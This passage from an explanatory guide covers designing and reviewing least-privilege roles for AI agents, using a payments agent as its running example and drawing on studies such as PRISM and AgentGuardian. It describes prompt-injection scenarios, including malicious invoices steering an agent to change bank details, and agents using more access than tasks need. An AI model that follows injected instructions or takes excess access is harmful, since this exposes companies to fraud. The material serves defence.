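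More seriously, the smallest set of roles may not be the most useful. The company might prefer four roles, one for the three reading permissions and one each for the payment, supplier and email permissions. Ene and colleagues also discuss a measure that adds the number of roles to the number of entries in both assignments. By that measure, the three-role solution scores 3 + 5 + 13 = 21 and the four-role one scores 4 + 9 + 7 = 20, so the larger set is slightly simpler. Neither calculation takes into account whether Maria should be able to create a supplier and draft a payment to it.

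Role mining also reproduces mistakes. If Maria still had "export ledger" from an old audit project, an exact solution would need a fourth role just to preserve that permission. *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise* argues that matching such mistakes makes matters worse, and describes a version of role mining that accepts a limited number of differences from the original table. If the company allowed one difference, three roles would be enough and Maria would lose the permission.

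The software still can't determine which differences in permissions are safe. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024) criticises a common version of the role mining problem for treating lost and added permissions alike. If Maria loses "export ledger" by mistake, she can ask for it back, but mistakenly giving Ana "release payment" might let her send money without anyone noticing the error.

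### Records of what an agent does

A new agent has no row in the table. The company could copy Maria's row, but that would give the agent supplier permissions its job doesn't require. The company could instead let the agent work for a while and derive a role from its logs.

AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that drafts access policies from up to 90 days of an account's activity. Each draft is a template containing the permissions the account used. An administrator reviews the template, adds or removes permissions, and specifies which resources they cover. In its guidance on agents, AWS recommends starting an agent's role with no permissions and using these drafts as a baseline for what to add.

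The drafts need careful review. The tool doesn't identify individual actions on stored data, so if the company keeps its invoices as files in Amazon's S3 storage, the template won't show how the agent used them. A 90-day period can miss year-end work. The tool also analyses refused actions, so if a malicious invoice led the agent to try to change bank details, the administrator should check that the failed attempt hasn't added that permission to the draft.

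*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) creates the missing records during a trial period before full deployment. Users give the agent normal work, and the system records which tools it calls, with what inputs and in what order. The system then builds a graph of permitted steps. The agent may call tool *b* directly after tool *a* only if it did so in at least one acceptable run during the trial. The system also generalises from the inputs, for example by turning a list of colleagues' email addresses into a rule that permits any address at the company.

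An ordinary role doesn't restrict the sequence of an agent's actions, so the graph adds useful protection. If the payments agent always opened the order before drafting a payment during the trial, the system could later block it from drafting one without that step. But Abaev and colleagues assume that nobody misleads the agent during the trial. A malicious invoice in that period could cause the system to permit behaviour it should prevent.

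The company can remove odd behaviour from the records by discarding rare entries or having IT staff review them. Discarding them automatically is risky because a rare action may be essential. If the payments agent handles a credit note only twice in 1,000 invoices, discarding actions that occur in fewer than 1% of cases would remove the permission it needs for those two.

Frequent actions can be unnecessary too. Agents often choose a more powerful tool than the task requires, so a policy based on their logs would continue to allow those tools. *VEPA* (2026), a system that updates agents' rules over time, cites earlier research in which overly permissive rules were a central concern when logs were sparse.

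Training an agent to avoid excess access can make its logs a better guide for designing its role. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 simulated tasks and penalised it for using more access than each task required. In the best of three training runs, the share of runs with excess access on 500 other tasks fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share that succeeded safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. However, designers must first solve the design problem for the training tasks by specifying sufficient access for each one. Tu and Tu recommend such training in addition to enforced permissions.

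### Taking tools away

*PRISM*, published in November 2026 by Luo and colleagues at Peking University, tests whether an agent needs the tools it used by removing tools and rerunning the task. A log can't establish this because it shows only that the agent used them.

One example is an assistant for software operations with 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk. It often had to find out from the logs why a software release had failed and then file a bug report. In 31% of runs with full access, the assistant searched the logs using the terminal, a powerful tool that can run other programs. A method based on frequency of use would therefore keep the terminal.

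When Luo and colleagues removed the terminal, the assistant read copies of the logs in cloud storage and completed the task about as often as before. Removing the tool for reading cloud files reduced its success rate from 93% to 5%, and removing the tool for creating reports reduced it to 8%. The final role left out the terminal, so an attacker who hid instructions in a log could reach only one high-risk tool, the one for creating reports.

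PRISM measures how much a task needs a tool *t* by comparing success with and without it. If *S* is the set of other tools available,

*need*(*t*) = Pr(success with *S* and *t*) − Pr(success with *S* alone)

For reading cloud files, the difference is 0.93 − 0.05 = 0.88. The difference depends on *S*, because a tool may matter only when a substitute is missing. With 47 tools there are about 141 trillion combinations, too many to test, so Luo and colleagues run 512 experiments on each of three benchmarks and train a model to predict success for the remaining combinations. They choose experiments whose outcome is uncertain, and favour those that keep high-risk tools but remove many others.

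The next stage groups tasks into roles. PRISM looks for groups that can share a small set of tools, with an extra penalty for high-risk tools, and stops adding roles when another would bring little improvement.

PRISM then prunes each role on the assumption that an attacker will take over whichever tool gives the widest access. With *blast*(*R*, *e*) for the share of high-risk tools that an attacker can reach in role *R* after taking over tool *e*, it looks for the role that minimises

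max { *blast*(*R*, *e*) : *e* ∈ *R* }

among the roles predicted to complete enough tasks. Since a task may have no single smallest set of permissions, as Xu found, PRISM offers the administrator several good candidates. For the software assistant, one candidate replaced creating a new report with commenting on an existing one.

If the classifier that assigns a role to each new task is unsure, the agent receives only the tools that the two most likely roles share, and a user must approve any others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

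Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks with 160 tools in total and compared it with other methods. The results are averages over five repetitions, so the number of roles may not be a whole number.

| Method | Roles | Tools per role | Tasks completed | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 1 | 45.7 | 79.4% | 100% |
| Classical role mining | 18.3 | 21.4 | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Role mining that tolerates noise | 15.6 | 19.0 | 67.8% | 61.7% |
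| PRISM | 6.7 | 9.9 | 78.2% | 15.9% |

The small fall in completed tasks under PRISM was not statistically significant. Agents completed fewer tasks and had a larger blast radius under classical role mining, because it dropped tools that they rarely used but needed, and kept high-risk tools that they used often.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to role mining, which had to work from the calls agents made under full access instead of permissions that somebody had assigned. Replacing PRISM's experiments with frequency counts is a better test of their value. This lowered the success rate to 69.5% and raised the blast radius to 31.2%. Leaving out the attacker stage raised the blast radius to 27.3% but barely changed the success rate, so two roles that work equally well can differ a good deal in how much they expose.

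Luo and colleagues also ran 486 prompt injection attacks. The agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 6.1% of them with PRISM's roles, compared with 58.2% with full access. Most of the remaining failures occurred in tasks that needed permission to write, so the roles couldn't prevent these failures without also preventing the tasks.

The prediction model was right about 88.7% of combinations with one or two tools missing, but only 81.4% of those that kept 20% to 40% of the tools. The final roles keep about 22%, so the lower figure is more relevant, and a company should test the agent with its final role before relying on it.

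All three benchmarks are simulations, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated tools return a narrower range of results than real ones. They tested only agents working alone, using four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assume the mix of tasks stays stable. If many new kinds of task appear, success will fall and users will have to approve more requests.

Tight permissions may affect newer models differently. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model. It used general restrictions of the kind many companies impose, rather than roles fitted to each task, and didn't measure whether they improved security. A role that works with one model could still cause another to fail, which is a reason to repeat the experiments before changing models.

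The payments company could run a small version of this experiment by hand. It would put 100 old invoices into a copy of the accounts system, run the agent with all five permissions, then remove them one at a time. The result depends heavily on what counts as success. If the agent only has to draft a payment, it may do just as well without "read purchase order", because it can copy the amount from the invoice. That permission would then look unnecessary, even though the agent needs it to catch inflated prices. The test should therefore include false invoices and count any payment drafted for one of them as a failure.

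Removing one permission at a time can also mislead when two permissions provide the same information. If a supplier's email address appears in both the supplier record and the purchase order, the agent can still send the query after losing access to one of them, but not after losing both.

### Letting a model draft the role

These experiments require a realistic copy of the company's systems, which may be expensive to build. Asking a language model which permissions the job needs would be cheaper. In PRISM's tests, the model was right about 72.1% of combinations with one or two tools missing and 64.9% of those with few tools left. This was more accurate than counting how often agents used each tool, but much less accurate than PRISM.

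Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* using 120 realistic command-line tasks. For each task, a model had to decide which files an agent could read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions, and automatic checks tested whether the task could succeed under the model's policy and whether an attack could.

When leading models wrote access policies, they often left out permissions the task required and granted access to sensitive files it didn't need. Making the models stricter or more generous would therefore correct one error and worsen the other. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Some kept writing broad policies that exposed sensitive files, while others kept writing narrow ones that caused tasks to fail.

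Yan and colleagues suggest that a model struggles because it has to find all the access a task needs and reject everything else in a single answer. They split this into two steps. The model first reasons through the task and lists all the access it might need, then checks whether each item is necessary and whether it is sensitive. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and made attacks less successful against every model tested.

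The wording of a request also affects the result. Tu and Tu describe FORTIS, a benchmark in which ten leading models had to choose the least powerful skill sufficient for a task. The models made more errors when requests were incomplete or emphasised convenience. A manager who asks for a role that lets the payments agent "clear invoices without bothering anyone" may get a much broader draft than one who describes the scenarios.

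Even so, a model can save designers work if it can't approve its own draft. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model proposes rules based on tool descriptions, records of legitimate tasks and past attacks that succeeded. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, then searches for gaps and conflicts and returns any counterexamples for revision. The payments company could use a solver to check whether any combination of proposed roles lets one agent both create a supplier and draft a payment. The solver can only check conditions someone has written down, so it wouldn't detect that the company had forgotten about bank details. *VEPA* also lets a model propose changes but tests them with fixed checks and by replaying earlier cases.

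*Trident* (2026) gives the model less freedom. People write a library of permission templates, and the model selects the ones a task needs. The model can narrow a template but can't widen it or write a new one. If a user asks the agent to pay a supplier at most $2,500, the model can lower the template's payment limit to that amount. A deceived model could still choose the wrong template, but it couldn't exceed the limits in the library.

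Zhou and Zhang note that deriving restrictions from a task saves people from writing each one by hand, but the result is correct only if the translation preserves what the user meant. A person should therefore compare the draft with the job description. Just asking for approval may achieve little because of consent fatigue. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of a coding agent's permission requests, though many of those requests were probably reasonable. The software could help by showing which scenario each permission comes from and marking any permission without one.

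For the payments agent, the company could write the job description and scenarios first, then have a model list any access they might have missed. The model should do this before it reads any supplier's invoice, so that instructions hidden in an invoice can't influence the draft. The company could then remove permissions in its test system, individually and in combination. Surapani and colleagues recommend measuring legitimate requests refused and the burden on users, as well as attacks prevented. The same tests could show how many legitimate requests are refused.

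The "email outside the company" permission would probably stay in the role after testing, because the agent can't question a supplier without it. But the tests can't show whether the agent should be writing to suppliers at all. If there are only five queries a week, Chloe could send them, and the agent's role would need one fewer high-risk permission.

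## Reviewing and revising roles over time

Testing can show that a role fits an agent's work at the time. The work, the tools, the model and the people responsible for the agent later change, and if nobody revises the role, it gradually stops matching the job.

### How a role drifts

Roles often become too broad through steps that seem reasonable at the time. In Microsoft's example, the team widened its "Reader" agent's access so that the agent could fix the problems it found. Microsoft describes a similar habit in pilot projects, where a team grants an administrator role to get an agent working and never narrows the role afterwards.

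The payments agent could drift in the same way. Suppose it starts with only the accounts reader role and reports any payment a clerk drafted for the wrong amount. After a few months, a manager asks it to correct those drafts itself. It needs one more permission, "draft payment", but the administrator copies Maria's two clerk roles because they already work for her. The agent's blast radius rises from zero to 3/7, when 1/7 would have been enough.

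People ask for the permissions they lack but rarely ask to lose any, so permissions accumulate. O'Connor and Loomis (2010) call this permission drift in *Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control*, a study for NIST. Their most expensive example is a trader at the French bank Société Générale whose account still had old back-office permissions. These let him bypass the bank's controls and make fraudulent trades that cost it billions. Roles can also accumulate unneeded permissions, and everyone who holds a shared role receives them.

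Many companies seem to give agents too wide a role at first. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 62% of whom agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. When asked for their two main controls on AI, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the least common answer. About a quarter had seen an agent reach data it shouldn't have. A vice-president at Illumio, which sells software for restricting access within networks, says in the article that companies plan to tighten an agent's access once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it fits what O'Connor and Loomis found among employees 16 years earlier.

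### How much excess builds up

A simple model shows why the time between reviews matters. Suppose a company's agents together gain *d* unneeded permissions each month, and a review every *T* months removes them all. The excess is zero just after a review and climbs steadily to *dT* just before the next one, so on average

*excess* = *dT* ÷ 2

If the agents gain two unneeded permissions a month, the average excess is 3 permissions with quarterly reviews and 12 with annual ones. These averages hold only if every review finds and removes all the excess, and real reviews fall far short of that.

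Control AC-6(7) in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, NIST's catalogue of security controls for the US government, requires an organisation to review privileges at a frequency it chooses, and to remove or reassign them where necessary. NIST explains that the need for a privilege can change with an organisation's work, its technology or the threats it faces. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, requires at least one review a year, according to Cloudaware's *AC-6(7) Review of User Privileges (M)(H)*.

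### The work of a review

Suppose the company has grown and now runs 200 agents with 15 permissions each. If it assigned the permissions individually, each review would require

200 × 15 = 3,000 decisions

If the agents instead share 20 roles of 15 permissions, and each agent has one role, reviewers check the contents of each role and then whether each agent has the right one:

20 × 15 + 200 = 500 decisions

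The saving depends on agents in the same role doing similar work. If only one of ten agents in a role needs "export ledger", keeping the permission leaves nine agents with excess access, and removing it stops the tenth from working. To avoid both problems, the reviewer would have to move that agent to another role, which adds work to the next review.

In O'Connor and Loomis's survey, companies spent an average of 3.91 hours per employee per year maintaining access rules with separate access lists, and 2.74 hours with roles. This saving of about 30% is much smaller than the fall from 3,000 decisions to 500, but maintaining the rules involves more than checking permissions one by one. Roles also make the decisions easier to understand. One respondent said that business managers could judge a role named after a job, but not the name of a mainframe transaction. But another organisation had created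 so many roles that maintaining them had become a burden.

### What reviewers miss

In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed people about access reviews and found that scale, technical complexity, frequency and human error made the work difficult. Reviewers usually have other jobs, and a large organisation may not finish one review before the next begins.

Most access reviewers approve nearly everything. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a case study in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they looked at. Baumer and colleagues also interviewed ten specialists, who estimated that 22.8% of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations are excessive. The case-study company may have had fewer excessive permissions than that, since the two figures come from different sources, but the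 gap is very large.

Reviewers have good reasons to approve existing permissions. If a reviewer wrongly removes one, somebody complains within days and the reviewer gets the blame, whereas probably nobody notices one that is wrongly kept, and everyone who approved it before shares the responsibility. Forcing reviewers to justify their decisions doesn't necessarily help. One specialist's company required a note with each decision, and a reviewer typed question marks into every box.

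Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment with 102 participants, mostly students of business computing and IT security. Each reviewed 160 permissions in a fictional marketing department, half of them unnecessary, using a one-page guide to who did what. They took 22 minutes on average. The reported error rates imply that they removed about 61 of the 80 unnecessary permissions and wrongly removed about nine of the 80 legitimate ones. They left roughly a quarter of the unnecessary permissions in place even though they had clear information, no colleagues who might object and far more excess to find than a real reviewer would.

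The experiment also tested whether preselected answers help. When the software had already marked every permission for removal, participants removed about 77 permissions, compared with 68 when it had marked nothing. They finished sooner and felt less frustrated, but their decisions were no more accurate. Two participants accepted the preselected answer every time. Two of the paper's four authors work for Nexis, which makes the review software used in the experiment, though the finding on accuracy does not favor its product.

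At the participants' pace of about eight seconds a decision, 3,000 decisions would take nearly seven hours and 500 would take about 70 minutes. Few people could concentrate on this for seven hours, so having fewer decisions probably makes the review better as well as shorter. Baumer and colleagues suggest dividing reviews into meaningful groups, such as one application or everyone who has left, and sometimes checking only what has changed.

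Incomplete reviews also alter the model. If each review removes only a share *r* of the excess, the rest carries over to the next one. The excess grows until each review removes as much as has built up since the last, and from then on its average is

*excess* = *dT* × (1/*r* − 1/2)

With two unneeded permissions a month, this gives:

| Share of excess that each review removes | Quarterly reviews | Annual reviews |
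|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 9 | 36 |
| 5% | 117 | 468 |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if reviewers removed 1.2% of all permissions when 22.8% were excessive, although the excess would take many years to reach the levels shown. Quarterly reviews beat a perfect annual review only if each one removes more than 40% of the excess. A company whose reviewers approve almost everything would therefore gain more from one careful review a year than from four careless ones.

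### One review cycle

A careful review needs evidence about each permission, so that the reviewer isn't guessing from its name. For the payments agent with Maria's two clerk roles, the company could proceed as follows:

1. List the agent, its current owner, its purpose and all its roles. If an agent has no owner, suspend it until somebody takes responsibility for it.
2. Compare the permissions it holds with those it has used. The agent has read records and drafted payments, but it has never created a supplier or changed bank details.
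3. Test the removals. Run the agent on old invoices, including false ones, without the two unused permissions.
4. Check what its roles allow in combination, and whether anyone who controls the agent also approves its payments.
5. Have the owner approve the new role, together with someone who has no control over the agent.
6. Release it in stages. For the first two weeks, only record the calls that the new role would refuse. Then enforce the role for a few suppliers, and finally for all of them.
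7. Set a date on which the assignment expires unless the owner renews it.

The second step depends on complete logs. In the survey that Zorz reports, 84% of respondents said they could see how their AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The rest can't tell with confidence which permissions their agents have used. Even complete logs can't prove that an agent needed the permissions it used, so PRISM removes tools and reruns the tasks.

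Recording would-be refusals before enforcing them lets the company find mistakes without stopping work. The agent keeps its excess permissions for those two weeks, though, so the company should immediately remove any as dangerous as the ability to create suppliers and draft payments to them. It should also keep the previous version of the role so that an administrator can quickly restore a permission that turns out to be necessary. Microsoft recommends practising this sort of recovery in advance, and also practising how to disable an agent's identity and undo its changes.

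An expiry date on an agent's access means that a forgotten agent loses its access instead of keeping it indefinitely. But an agent still in use could also lose access if its owner is on holiday when the date arrives. If that agent pays suppliers, they won't get paid. The software should warn the owner and a deputy several weeks ahead.

### Rare but necessary permissions

A reviewer who relies on logs can remove a permission the agent rarely needs, just as a role drafted from logs can omit it. Suppose the company has a second agent that helps with the annual audit and exports the ledger every January. In a July review, the last 90 days of logs would show no use of "export ledger". The reviewer would remove the permission, and the agent would be unable to export the ledger for the audit in January.

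Needs that arise at random are harder to plan for. If an agent needs a permission *k* times a year on average, and the occasions are independent, the chance that a record covering *m* days contains no use at all is

e^(−*km*/365)

A 90-day record has a 61% chance of showing no use of a permission the agent needs twice a year, and a 5% chance for one it needs monthly. Extending the record to a full year cuts the first figure to about 14%, but a permission the agent stopped needing last autumn would then still look useful this summer.

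The reviewer can make a rarely used permission temporary instead of abolishing it. The audit agent can lose "export ledger" from its baseline but keep it within its ceiling, so that someone can grant it for a few days each January. An attacker who takes over the agent in July then can't export the ledger without getting a person to approve it. This works well for predictable needs, but for urgent ones the company has to make sure somebody can approve the elevation at any hour.

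Removing too many permissions also creates security risks. O'Connor and Loomis found that employees without all the permissions they needed were only 58% as productive, and warned that these employees may borrow a colleague's account. An agent might look for another tool that gets the same result, or its owner might give it a much broader role to stop the failures.

### Events that should trigger a review

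Some changes make a role out of date overnight, so the company shouldn't wait for the next scheduled review.

| Event | Why the role may no longer fit |
|---|---|
| A new tool | It may give the agent a dangerous combination, such as reading bank details and posting to a website |
| A changed tool definition | The tool for drafting payments may now also submit them for approval |
| A new model | It may choose different tools, or fail under limits that the old model could work with |
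| A changed workflow | An agent that only reported wrong drafts may now have to correct them |
| A departed owner | Nobody answers for the agent, or its new owner may be the person who approves its payments |

Microsoft recommends requiring re-approval when a workflow changes materially. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, ask more generally when a grant of permissions should survive a change in the agent or its circumstances. They add several events to those in the table. An agent may start passing work to a new sub-agent, which shouldn't automatically receive all of the agent's permissions. Someone may weaken the logging or approval rules that made the original grant safe. The agent may also save something it has read as a lasting instruction. For example, if the payments agent saves the claim "our invoices never need a purchase order" from a supplier's misleading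 email, that claim can affect every later invoice from the supplier.

A full review after every change would be unmanageable, because an agent with a memory changes all the time. Zhang and Zhang propose a "transition envelope", a list of the kinds of change an agent can undergo while keeping a particular grant. The company could allow the payments agent to store suppliers' preferred date formats and receive minor updates to its invoice reader, but not to change models or add tools. If a change falls outside the envelope, the system suspends the grant before the agent's next sensitive action, even if the agent's permissions cover that action.

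These changes can be hard to detect. Software can record a fingerprint of each tool's definition and raise an alarm when the definition changes, but an outside service can alter what a tool does without altering its definition. A fingerprint of the agent's entire state would catch every change to the agent itself, including thousands of harmless ones. Neither method catches a change that is only in the work the agent is given. If a manager starts sending the payments agent invoices for property purchases, its model, tools and instructions stay the same, but a mistake could cost far more.

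### What refusals and elevations reveal

Between reviews, the company can track how often the system refuses the agent's calls and how often the agent needs just-in-time elevation. It needs to break these figures down by permission and type of task, because the totals can hide a task that the agent always fails. Suppose the system refuses 30 of the payments agent's 10,000 calls in a month, a rate of only 0.3%. If the agent received 30 credit notes that month and the system refused a call for each one, the agent failed on all of them.

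| Pattern | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| The system keeps refusing the same call during ordinary work | The role lacks something the job needs, or the agent keeps trying a tool it could do without |
| Refusals cluster around one supplier's invoices | The invoices contain malicious instructions |
| Refusals fall almost to zero | The role fits well, or somebody has made it too broad |
| People approve the same elevation every day | The baseline is too small, or the approvers have stopped reading the requests |
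| Nobody has granted a particular elevation for a year | The ceiling is too high, or the need is rare |

Each pattern has both an innocent and a worrying explanation, or at least two possible remedies, so none should change a role automatically. For example, if the payments agent requests elevation for "draft payment" 40 times a day and always has a matching invoice, a fixed rule could grant the requests without human approval. If it requests "change supplier bank details" every day, adding that permission to the baseline would remove the interruptions but also the last check on a fraudulent invoice. The company should instead find out why the agent needs to ask.

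### Calendar reviews or continuous adjustment

Software could also revise permissions continuously. A simple version removes any permission that an agent hasn't used for 90 days. In the earlier model, each of the two unneeded permissions that arrive every month would then stay for three months, so the average excess would be

2 × 3 = 6

That is half the excess of a perfect annual review but twice that of a perfect quarterly one, and automation avoids reviewer fatigue. Cutting the limit to 30 days would reduce the excess to 2, but a permission the agent needs once a month on average has a 37% chance of going unused in any 30-day period. The rule also keeps any unneeded permission that the agent uses, as does a role drafted from logs.

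Zhang and Zhang propose a system that can also add permissions. Software may reduce an agent's permissions at any time, but may increase them only if the agent meets conditions set in the original grant.

As with just-in-time elevation, no increase can exceed the ceiling. The ceiling stays fixed for the life of the grant, and only a new grant from the user can raise it. Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can then cause an effect outside the ceilings users have set. They assume that an outside monitor checks every sensitive action and correctly identifies everything the action could do, that the agent can't alter the monitor, and that any sub-agents stay within the same limits.

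The fixed ceiling matters because agents can produce much of the evidence for their own promotion. Suppose the payments agent may handle larger invoices after 500 correct payments. Its record is good evidence that it can handle ordinary invoices, but weak evidence of how it would respond to a malicious one. An attacker could also send dozens of small, legitimate invoices to help it qualify. Zhang and Zhang accept such records as a reason to let an agent use more of what the ceiling already allows. For a stronger guarantee, they want evidence the agent can't create, such as an independent evaluation or fresh approval from a person.

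They haven't measured how the system performs. They suggest that a first study record how often old grants survive a change, how often agents then do something unauthorised, how often harmless changes cause a suspension, and how often users have to approve a new grant. They also acknowledge that choosing the ceiling is difficult. If it's too high, the guarantee means little, and if it's too low, it interrupts useful work.

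On current evidence, automatically reducing high-risk permissions seems worthwhile if people can reverse the reductions quickly. When the team that runs a tool also controls its rules, as in the later months of Malik and colleagues' deployment, it can make a correction in less than a day. Automatic increases are harder to justify. The payments agent has few permissions, and a person can easily decide on each addition. Automating these decisions would save more time at a company with thousands of agents, but an attacker would also have more agents to groom.

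Scheduled reviews are still necessary to decide what can't be determined from logs, such as whether the payments agent should still be writing to suppliers or whether its owner is still the right person. They are also a good time to reconsider the ceiling. The software can handle unused permissions between reviews, so reviewers have fewer decisions to make at the annual review and more time for each.
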